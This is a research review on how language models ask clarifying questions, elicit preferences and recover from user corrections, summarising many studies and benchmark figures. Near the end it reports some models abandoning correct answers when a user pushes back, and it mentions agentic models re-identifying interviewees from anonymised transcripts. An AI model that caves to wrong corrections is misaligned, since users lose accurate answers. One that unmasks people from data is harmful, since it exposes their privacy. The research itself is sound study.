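When people need clarification, they make the most specific request they can, often proposing an interpretation for the other person to confirm. Models can do this too. *CollabLLM* gives the example of an assistant asking whether to keep the conclusion as engaging as the introduction, which the user can answer in one word. The 35% of Claude Code's stops that offer a choice between approaches are similar, since the user only has to pick one. Nobody seems to have sorted a large set of models' questions into the three types that Dingemanse and colleagues used, so we don't know how often models ask each type.

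Other evidence is less favourable. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which models without special training asked generic, shallow questions that had little to do with the trouble, although users prefer specific ones. In *Ambig-SWE*, Llama asked whether there were "any existing workarounds", which would fit almost any bug report. DeepSeek asked overly specific questions about details of the code that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked three questions whatever the problem was.

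The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked only for what they couldn't find there, which fits the principle of least collaborative effort. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder six, yet by the researchers' measure they obtained almost the same amount of information. Two extra questions are a small burden for one report, but a developer with thirty reports would have sixty more to answer.

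Models that listen to speech are poor at the simplest kind of repair, the "Huh?" that people say without thinking when they miss a crucial word. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the crucial words in recordings with silence or noise, so that no listener could answer the question. A model scored full marks for asking about the missing part and half marks for a general "I don't know". Gemini 2.5 did best on one of two datasets, with 63 out of 100, but scored 11 on the other, which has longer recordings. GPT-4o scored 25 and 36, and the five open models mostly did worse. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

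Whether models ask too many or too few questions seems to depend on the test. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that ten models tested on the ClarifyMT-Bench benchmark asked too few, and that the problem got worse as conversations went on. But Lachenmaier and colleagues cite work in which models asked more questions than people do, and asked more as the conversation advanced. People usually give up on a repair after a turn or two. Both findings could be right, because a model can ask many needless questions and still fail to ask the important one.

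People often disagree about when to ask, so their behaviour is an unreliable standard for judging a model's timing. Madureira and Schlangen had three annotators predict when the original player in their clip-art game had asked for clarification. The annotators averaged only 0.51 out of 1, and trained models scored at most 0.41. It is better to check whether the question improved the result, as *SWE-Clar* does.

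### Users who always answer

Nearly all the gains above come from tests with simulated users, which will answer any number of questions and usually have a precise goal. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people. *SWE-Clar* uses a second model to check every reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. This keeps the test fair to the agents, but real users' replies aren't checked this way.

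Suppose an agent sends the manager six questions about the report. A simulated manager answers all six, but the real one is busy, answers the first two and adds "otherwise use your judgement". If those two were about spelling and font, and the question about cutting sections came fifth, the agent still has to guess about the sections. Training with a simulated user gives the agent no reason to ask about the sections first unless the simulated user sometimes stops answering.

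Results can also depend on which model plays the user. The 72% in *STaR-GATE* came from tests with the same simulated user that the model had trained with. With a different simulated user the figure fell to 65%, and with another it never rose above 62%. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that these two models may have been worse at playing a person. Still, replacing one language model with another removed about a third or more of the advantage over 50%, so the full advantage may not hold with people.

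Madureira and Schlangen point out that the approach is somewhat circular. To learn to handle misunderstandings by talking, a model needs a partner who misunderstands and responds as people do, and building that partner is much the same problem.

Simulated users can also make models look worse than they would with real people. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* could only repeat what was in the report, whereas a person might look something up or mention a problem that nobody asked about. With simulated users, the trained model in *CollabLLM* produced about 8% less text per document than the version prompted to ask. In the one direct check with real users, it saved them nearly 16% of their time. Text and time are different measures, but the model clearly still helped when the users were real.

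Simulated users are least realistic when the person they stand in for hasn't made up their mind. A language model given a hidden goal already has its answer, so a question can only extract it. Wu and colleagues' participants began with a rough idea of what to write, and one praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". A good question might do the same for a manager who has never considered whether the board needs the appendix, but no score based on a fixed goal would count that benefit.

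## Does interviewing people reveal more than collecting labels?

A clarifying question deals with one request, but the answer can also help with later ones. If the colleague learns that the board reads at most ten pages, she can finish this report and use the same limit for the next one. Preference elicitation means choosing questions whose answers reveal what a person wants, and much of the research on it focuses on preferences that last beyond a single request.

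Asking is more worthwhile when the answer reveals a lasting preference. When the assistant was 70% sure and a wrong draft took two minutes to fix, guessing lost 0.6 minutes on average, so a one-minute question wasn't worth asking. But if the manager sends twenty such reports a year and the assistant forgets every correction, guessing loses 12 minutes, and asking once and remembering the answer would save 11 of them. The risk is that the assistant applies the answer where it doesn't belong. The next report may be for engineers who want every section, and an assistant that has recorded "cut whole sections" as a fact about the manager won't ask.

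### Choosing the next comparison

Robotics researchers studied how to choose informative questions before language models could conduct interviews. Their robots learn a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour by weighing features such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The robot starts with many candidate sets of weights. It shows a person two behaviours, asks which is better, and uses the answer to update the probability of each set. Many answers about randomly chosen pairs add little information, so an active method calculates which pair is expected to reveal the most about the weights.

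*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes the ideal question as one that removes as many candidates as possible. People sometimes pick the worse option by mistake, so the robot lowers a candidate's probability instead of ruling it out completely. A method called volume removal picks the pair whose answer should remove the most probability in total.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, points out a flaw in volume removal: it often shows people two nearly identical behaviours. Suppose a system thinks a manager is equally likely to value brevity or completeness, and that people choose in line with their values 90% of the time. If it offers a short draft and a complete one, either answer is equally likely in advance, so volume removal gives the pair its top score. Two almost identical drafts also get the top score, because people choose between them at random. By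 contrast, expected information gain, the measure described earlier for clarifying questions, is 0.53 bits for the short and complete drafts and zero for the almost identical ones.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two methods in simulations and with real users, some of whom judged a physical robot. Choosing questions by information gain took fewer questions, led to fewer wrong answers, and avoided pairs that users couldn't tell apart. *APReL* also includes a method based on regret, for designers who need only the best behaviour and not the whole reward function. An assistant shortening a report is usually in that position, since it doesn't need to learn the manager's unrelated preferences, such as which fonts they like.

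Developers can use the same idea to personalise a language model. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method for finding one user's favourite among 20 candidate texts or 40 images. The user sees two at a time, comparing their current favourite with a series of others. This is less work than reading all 20 texts.

Active selection makes each comparison more useful, but each answer still gives at most one bit of information and no reason for the choice. The system also can't learn about anything missing from its features or its pool of drafts. If all twenty drafts keep the appendix, no series of comparisons will reveal that the board never looks at appendices. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* got slightly more information from each comparison by adding a question about which feature mattered in the choice. In tests with 20 sets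 of known preferences, this method learned much faster than comparisons alone, especially when the person answering was fully aware of their own preferences.

### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict how those people would answer questions it hadn't asked. Each of the 388 participants covered one of three topics. The published version (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each test and adds some checks.

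| Topic | What GPT-4 had to find out | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | What the person likes to read online | 16 articles |
| Morality | When, if ever, the person thinks stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable | 28 situations |
| Email addresses | What the person thinks a valid address looks like | 54 addresses |

GPT-4 interviewed three groups, each in a different format. It asked the first group open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. It asked the second group yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked articles about health. It asked the third group to judge examples it had made up, such as an article about fusion cooking.

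Other participants had no interviewer. Some spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles topic, two more groups labelled real news articles as ones they would or wouldn't read. One group saw articles picked at random, and the other saw articles picked to cover 15 subject clusters. GPT-4 then made its predictions from what each person had written or labelled.

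Li and colleagues scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's real answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 80%, the prediction scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. For each minute, they measured how far this score had risen above GPT-4's score without any information about the person, then took the area under the curve. A method that gets useful information in the first minute therefore scores higher than one that gets the same information in the fourth. They also asked people to rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

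By this measure, open-ended questions predicted what people wanted to read significantly better than labelled articles or written paragraphs did. They also did better than written paragraphs on email addresses, and roughly as well on morality. People generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and found the yes-or-no questions and made-up examples easier.

The paper shows the size of these gains only in a bar chart, and its other results suggest some caution. In the 2023 version, interviews beat written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons by the area measure and six of ten by the other. (Three formats and three topics would make nine, so it isn't clear what the tenth was.) Many of the differences were no longer significant when Li and colleagues looked only at the predictions after five minutes. Interviews seem to reach the useful information sooner and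 then level off.

The result for email addresses is also weaker than it sounds. The written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information did, so they were easy to beat, and open-ended interviews weren't significantly better than no information either. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open-ended interviews still came out ahead on articles but fell behind on email addresses. One person had said that an address didn't need a dot after the @ sign, and GPT-4o wrongly concluded that they would reject "user@domain.edu".

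This study comes close to directly testing narrow answers against wide ones. Everyone had the same five minutes, the same model made the predictions, and people labelled articles for themselves, so no annotator had to judge a stranger's request. But the width of the answers wasn't the only difference. GPT-4, as the interviewer, could adapt its questions to earlier answers, while the labelled articles came from a fixed pool. The instructions also invited labellers, as well as interviewees, to "respond naturally", so labellers could add a few words. GPT-4 also read the labels as text, and a model built for fitting labels might have learned more from them.

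Participants also couldn't repair misunderstandings as they would in a conversation. Li and colleagues had tried letting people talk freely with the model, but it tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task. In the experiment, they told participants not to ask follow-up questions. A transcript with Mixtral, an open model they also tried, shows the dangers of this. A participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as a way to build resilience for a post-apocalyptic scenario.

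### Letting a statistical model pick the question

All four of these researchers also worked on OPEN, a system that Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, designed to combine interviews with the older statistical methods. Language models can think of features that might matter and ask about them in plain English, but they are poor at keeping track of what they don't yet know. Statistical methods have the opposite strengths. OPEN divides the work between them:

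1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A statistical model creates many imaginary readers, each with a different set of weights for the features. The weights vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The statistical model considers every choice between two articles that have two of the features each, and picks the choice with the highest expected information gain. Ten features allow 45 such articles and 990 pairs.
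4. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question, with a sample article for each option.
5. The statistical model uses the answer to update its beliefs about the imaginary readers, and creates a new set of them for the next question.

The update uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the question offers a choice between an article about science and health and one about politics and sport. An imaginary reader whose weights favour science and health by two points would choose the first article 88% of the time, while one whose weights favour politics and sport by two points would choose it 12% of the time. If the real person picks science and health, and both readers seemed equally likely to match that person before, the science reader is now about seven times as likely to match as the other.

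Handa and colleagues tested each method on roughly 40 people, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. When GPT-4 predicted these choices, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, which agrees with Li and colleagues. But OPEN's comparisons worked even better when its own statistical model made the predictions. Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, that model also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did.

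So narrow answers looked weak partly because GPT-4 used them poorly. We still don't know which kind of answer contains more information, because OPEN's statistical model can't process open-ended answers, so nobody could test it on them. The test also suited OPEN because people had to choose between two articles, as they had in OPEN's questions.

The wording of the questions mattered too. Some participants saw OPEN's comparisons as bare lists of features, without GPT-4's translation. Their answers led to significantly worse predictions, and one of them reported being "thoroughly confused". *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) still has the language model choose the questions, but the model first simulates possible answers to find questions that reduce its uncertainty. The paper applies this method to opinion polls and student assessment.

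### Turning answers into written rules

GPT-4 had to infer people's preferences from the raw transcript every time it made a prediction. CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), instead turns the conversation into a short list of rules. It starts with sample requests that have several reasonable responses, such as fetching a drink to go with a sandwich. A language model looks for differences between the responses, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about those the person hasn't yet mentioned. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

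CLIPR keeps checking the rules as it uses them. If the person starts rejecting its decisions unusually often, it can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. It adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well on decisions the person has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, 8 of 33 proposed changes passed this test.

Written rules also make some mistakes visible. In an excerpt from the user study, a participant asks CLIPR to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the resulting rule is to avoid it "after lunch". For someone who eats at noon, this would rule out a 1 pm coffee that the original request allowed, but they could spot the error by reading the rule. The same error would be much harder to find in the weights of a reward model.

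Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with eight other methods on three sets of household tasks and averaged the results over four language models. One of those methods was GATE, Li and colleagues' interview method. The table shows how often CLIPR and five of the other methods chose what the simulated user wanted.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying objects away | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
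| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE, which keeps the interview transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER, which learns from users' edits (better version) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| TidyBot, which writes rules from labelled examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

Labelled examples did as well as CLIPR on the kitchen requests but were no help in fetching objects. The fetching task depends on an order of preference within each of ten categories, such as Coke, then Pepsi, then Sprite. Eleven labelled examples can't show ten orders, whereas a person can state one in a single sentence. CLIPR's lead over CIPHER in tidying means little, because CLIPR's results varied by about 15 points from one language model to another.

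The simulated user was Claude Opus 4.6 answering from a fixed profile, so these figures measure how well each method recovers preferences already written down. Hyk and Saisubramanian therefore also had 30 people aged 18 to 30 try CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in random order. CLIPR and GATE both learned from answers to up to five open-ended questions.

| Test scenarios | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
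| 14 similar to those used for learning | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| 41 with new objects, settings or constraints | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over GATE was significant on the similar scenarios (about two of the 14) but not on the new ones. Every method also did better on the new scenarios, which Hyk and Saisubramanian had meant to be harder. The study therefore gives little evidence that written rules carry over to new situations better than a transcript does.

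CLIPR and GATE both used interviews, so comparing them shows the value of processing the answers well, not of interviewing instead of collecting labels. The accuracy figures also may not quite measure what participants themselves wanted, because the researchers kept the preference profile fixed across methods and each scenario came with a correct answer. However, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately, and they found it less effort than CIPHER.

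### Do questions create the preferences they find?

All these methods assume that people already have preferences to report. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews decades of evidence that people often work out their preferences while answering, in which case the form of the question can change the answer.

In one experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers at a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

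Someone with a settled preference for the safe bet should ask more money for it than for the other bet. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the chances of winning when they choose. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding by adding incentives and other controls, but they replicated it. Later experiments eliminated the effect, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

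The effect also appears outside gambling. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to favour whichever quality is easiest to justify as the most important.

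Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who says they "always" want cold drinks probably had that preference before the interview. A later book of the same name, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), applies the idea to fields such as law, marketing and environmental policy. *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* argues that the context of the questions determines people's attitudes to risk.

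An interviewer has many chances to steer people. An interviewer who asks a manager "Which sections should I cut?" assumes that some sections have to go, and the manager who answers may come to think that this was always the plan. Because each question builds on earlier answers, one bad assumption can shape the rest of the interview.

Li and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. In the test, people interviewed by GPT-4 gave much the same answers as people who had written a paragraph. But comparing group averages wouldn't show whether the interviewer pushed some people one way and others the opposite way. Writing a paragraph may also shape what people think they want.

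Comparisons have this problem too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised qualities that only the rejected response had. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied the consistency of annotators in two datasets. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

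If every format influences the answer, a designer can at least choose the influence deliberately. Slovic quotes an earlier proposal that people who design surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also describes the philosopher MacLean's view that doctors seeking consent inevitably help patients form preferences, and should do so consciously, without dominating them. An assistant could similarly explain what the board would lose with the background section before asking whether to cut it, a discussion that collecting a label doesn't include.

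An interviewer can also say what it has understood and invite correction. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) adds this step to ordinary comparisons. First, a language model suggests reasons for choosing various options, and the system condenses these into about ten named qualities, such as emotional depth in films. After each choice, the system tells the person what it has inferred, for example that they love films with emotional depth. In one version, the person keeps or removes each inference. In another, they can change it to any of five levels, from "love" to "prefer to skip".

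Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. Restricting the statistical model to the named qualities improved its predictions, and people's edits could improve them further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves. This is good evidence that asking people about a comparison straight afterwards can recover part of what it leaves out.

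Wu's result is a reason for caution about relying on this, however. If people accept a false account of a choice they made moments ago, they may accept a false summary of their preferences too. The summary could even change what they want, since Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices affected their later ones. But Wu's page presented the selection as a fact and asked for reasons, while Wojtowicz and colleagues asked people whether each inference was right. To get real corrections, an interviewer should presumably also ask whether its inferences are right, and not treat a manager's silence as agreement.

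### What people can't put into words

Interviews also depend on people knowing why they like things. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position. They explained their choice by differences they thought they saw, and an interviewer would have recorded those explanations as preferences.

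People also overestimate how completely they have described what they want. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants rated how well they had covered their preferences about articles at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For the moral questions, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". That person probably hadn't thought of universities until they saw an example.

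People seem to find it especially hard to weigh their preferences against each other. Handa and colleagues asked people to rank OPEN's ten features by importance, and the rankings predicted which articles they chose less well than the weights OPEN learned from a few comparisons. A reader may know that they like both science and politics but not which they would pick on a busy morning, and a comparison requires them to choose.

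An interview is therefore the better way to learn that the board never reads appendices. A comparison may work better for learning what tone the board likes, because the manager might recognise that tone but not be able to describe it.

### What an interview gives away

A single choice between two drafts reveals little about the person who made it, but an interview about the same preferences may bring up their job, hobbies, health and family. Li and colleagues warn that even small amounts of such information can sometimes be used to predict other personal characteristics.

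Interview transcripts can reveal who was interviewed even when they contain no names. In December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of interviews between its AI interviewer and 1,250 professionals about their work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that the projects scientists described could often be matched to a published paper, which narrowed down who the interviewee was, sometimes to one person. *AgentDoxx* (2026) examined all 1,250 transcripts and linked 61 of them, about one in twenty, to a named individual. The dataset contains no names to check the matches against, so some may be wrong.

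An assistant that interviews its user doesn't need to publish the transcript, but it has to store something to remember the answers. Short rules can reveal less than a full conversation. The CLIPR participant who wanted healthier snacks also mentioned being on a diet, but the rule records only the preference for healthier snacks. Even so, a list of rules about food, alcohol and caffeine could suggest a medical condition. Hyk and Saisubramanian found that many rules written by one language model also work in others. This helps a user who changes assistants, but it also makes the list more useful to anyone else who obtains it.

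## Do models recover when a person corrects them?

An assistant can interview the manager well, ask a sensible question about the latest report, and still cut the wrong thing because it was confident about a part it misread. The manager then sees the mistake in the draft, and the outcome depends on how the assistant handles the correction.

People often need this kind of recovery too. For *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) had annotators read 200 text chats in which one person helped another fix a problem with the Ubuntu operating system. They looked for "friction", points where the two turned out to have been assuming different things. In one chat, the helper assumes that the other person can use a basic command and learns several messages later that they can't. Of the 60 chats that solved the problem, 32 (53%) contained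 friction, so those pairs had got past at least one misunderstanding. Among the other chats, 64% contained friction. The ordinary rate is probably lower, because the study oversampled long chats, which tend to contain more friction.

Models also miss chances to signal trouble, which leaves more errors for the user to catch. When Huang and colleagues hid crucial words in recordings, the models that were good at answering questions weren't always good at noticing that something was missing. On one dataset, Audio Flamingo 3 answered 82% of questions correctly when the crucial words were audible, but scored 6 out of 100 for repair when they were hidden. Qwen2-Audio answered 5.5% correctly but had the second-highest repair score, 38. Because Audio Flamingo 3 usually answers well when it can hear those words, its users might not suspect an error when it can't.

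### What a correction requires

Suppose the assistant has cut three sections from the manager's report, renumbered the others and rewritten the summary to match. It has also fixed a wrong date. The manager replies, "No, I meant the wording." To respond well, the assistant has to do five things:

1. Recognise that the manager is correcting its reading of the first message. Otherwise it might take the reply as a new request and polish the sentences of the shortened draft.
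2. Find what it misread, which here is the word "shorter".
3. Revise that reading, and tighten the sentences.
4. Keep everything the correction doesn't affect, including the corrected date.
5. Undo what it built on the mistake, by restoring the three sections, the numbering and the old summary.

The manager mentioned only the wording, so the assistant has to work out the last two steps itself. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes third-position repair as a chance to fix a misunderstanding before it becomes the basis for later action. A language model may already have taken much of that action, because the reply that reveals the misunderstanding can be a finished document.

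### Using the correction

In 2023, Balaraman and colleagues built the first large dataset of third-position repairs for testing language models, using questions and answers. Lachenmaier and colleagues report that the GPT models they tested often failed to use the user's correction properly.

Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, tested models that also process images. They had crowdworkers tell a simulated robot which of ten blank blocks to move and where to put it. The robot pointed at its choice, and if the choice was wrong, the worker corrected the robot. A correction such as "the block to the right" makes sense only to someone who knows which block the robot pointed at. The researchers collected 795 of these conversations, then had 22 people and several models take the robot's place.

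| | Right block after the instruction | Right block after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 41% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 24% | 13% |
| LLaVA 1.5, trained on instructions and corrections | 22% | 44% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 0% |
| Idefics2, trained on corrections only | 21% | 58% |

Random guessing would get 10%. GPT-4o improved by slightly more points than people did, so its main weakness was probably matching descriptions to blocks, not using corrections. The two smaller models did worse after a correction unless they had extra training. Without that training, a model would score zero if it kept pointing at the rejected block, and Idefics2 did score zero. Training on corrections helped Idefics2 choose blocks, but a version trained the same way to choose where to put them did worse than random guessing.

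Newer models fix a fault in a text more often when somebody points it out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, for instance by replacing the name of one software library with that of another. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error 86% of the time when told only to improve the answer, and 96% of the time when given feedback about the error. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%.

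They also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini resolved the complaint 70% of the time when it couldn't see the feedback and 89% when it could. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%. These figures are rough, because the model that judged the results agreed only weakly with a human annotator (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

But the researchers wanted feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they removed personal wishes, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. This filter excluded just over half of the feedback, including many of the corrections that reveal what a particular person wants. The results show that models can usually repair a faulty answer, which is easier than recovering from a misread request.

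### When a request arrives in pieces

Users also correct a model's assumptions without saying "no", by adding information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one of them, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per message. A model that answers straight away has to make up the missing numbers, and must later detect that the user has contradicted them.

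Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarising documents, and ran every instruction ten times in each format. On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from complete instructions and 46% of the time from split ones. Splitting the instructions also reworded them, but this explains little of the drop, because models given all the pieces in a single message scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction.

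A model can lose a third of its score in two ways. It might solve the same six problems out of ten every time, or it might be able to solve nine but succeed on each only about two times in three. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. They measured ability by a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability by the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles). Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to a gap of about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how a particular conversation went.

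Early assumptions seem to be one reason. On the programming and maths tasks, models averaged 31 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so the problems they answered early may have differed from those they answered late. But their answers also grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions, which suggests the models were patching their old attempts instead of starting again.

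The best evidence that old attempts do harm comes from restating the request. The table gives GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

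In the second and last rows, the user's final message to GPT-4o contains all the same information, so the 14-point difference must come from the conversation before it, including GPT-4o's own wrong answers. GPT-4o fails at the fifth step in handling a correction, which is undoing what was built on the mistake. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team recommends working around this by asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and taking the summary to a new conversation.

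### Newer models and changes of mind

The same article reports that models from GPT-5 onward lost 33% on average, down from 39%, and that some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the problem remained when models could look things up, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

More reasoning before answering may also help now, although the two reasoning models in the 2025 study got lost as badly as the others. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, more reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points. It did least to stop models from acting too early, which Laban and colleagues linked to the worst results.

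Laban suspected that users who change their minds would cause larger losses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, using 414 of the split instructions and eight models. The user proposes a change to one requirement, then accepts it in one version and rejects it in another. In an example of a rejected change, a user buying four bags suggests two instead, then decides to stay with four, so the right total is still $300. The figures below combine the paper's results for four kinds of task.

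| Model | One message | In pieces | In pieces, change accepted | In pieces, change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 61% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 63% | 60% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 56% | 50% | 54% |
| Average of all eight models | 92% | 55% | 50% | 47% |

Splitting the instruction still causes most of the loss. Some of the remaining loss occurs even when no requirement changes, because the average fell to 51% when the user only asked two questions about a requirement. The average was about one point lower than that with an accepted change and nearly four points lower with a rejected one. Some drops were much larger than the average. For example, one model's success rate on programming fell from 99% to 44% when the user renamed the function that a program had to contain.

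Models seem to have trouble separating what the user mentioned from what the user wants. Among tasks that a model failed only after the user rejected a change, 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected idea. When the user accepted a change, 31% of the new errors contained the old requirement. So if a manager writes "we could drop the appendix, actually no, keep it", the model may drop the appendix anyway. The risk grows as the user rejects more proposals. Across four models, rejecting four different proposals lowered accuracy by 21 points, while four rounds of harmless clarification lowered it by 8.

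A model may also make the requested change but break something else. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six older models, including GPT-4o, worked through eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it.

Training can reduce some of these losses. Chen and colleagues made two copies of a model. They gave one the current request as a single message, and trained the other to respond the same way when given the whole conversation. This raised the average accuracy of four smaller models from 40% to 51%. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a short running memory of the conversation. It then did better than models that used the full history, even when it too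 was given the full history.

### When the correction is wrong

A model that accepted every correction would do well on most of these tests, but it would also agree with users who are wrong. How far a model should defer to the user depends on what the user is correcting.

People have far more authority over what they meant than over facts. If the manager says "no, I meant the wording", the assistant has little reason to argue. Even if the manager originally wanted sections cut and has since changed their mind, the assistant should do what the manager wants now. But if the manager says "no, sales rose 12%" and the report has 8%, the manager may well be wrong. A single message can contain both kinds of correction. "No, I meant the growth figure, the 12% one" establishes which figure the manager means but not its value, so the assistant should switch to the growth figure and mention that it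 is 8% in the report.

Some invented numbers show how different the two cases are. Suppose the assistant was 70% sure that the manager wanted sections cut rather than the wording tightened. Only 1% of managers who wanted cuts would write "I meant the wording", while 50% of those who wanted tighter wording would. After that message, the assistant should put the probability that the manager wanted cuts at about 4%. Now suppose the assistant gets 97% of sales figures right, and users dispute 5% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After a user disputes a figure, the assistant still has a 76% chance of being right. It should recheck the figure, but not change it just because the user objected.

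Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five models respond to challenges over facts. They used the 2,600 unanswerable maths problems described earlier and 2,511 answerable ones. After each reply, right or wrong, a simulated user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" The researchers chose 36 because it was plausible but wasn't the answer to any of the problems. The table covers the answerable problems and gives ranges across the three challenges.

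| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Over 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

The figures in the second column are less certain, because the models got few of these problems wrong at first (Claude missed only about 50). The fifth model, Mistral 7B, was erratic, keeping 92% of its right answers when the user questioned the specific answer but only about 64% after the other two challenges.

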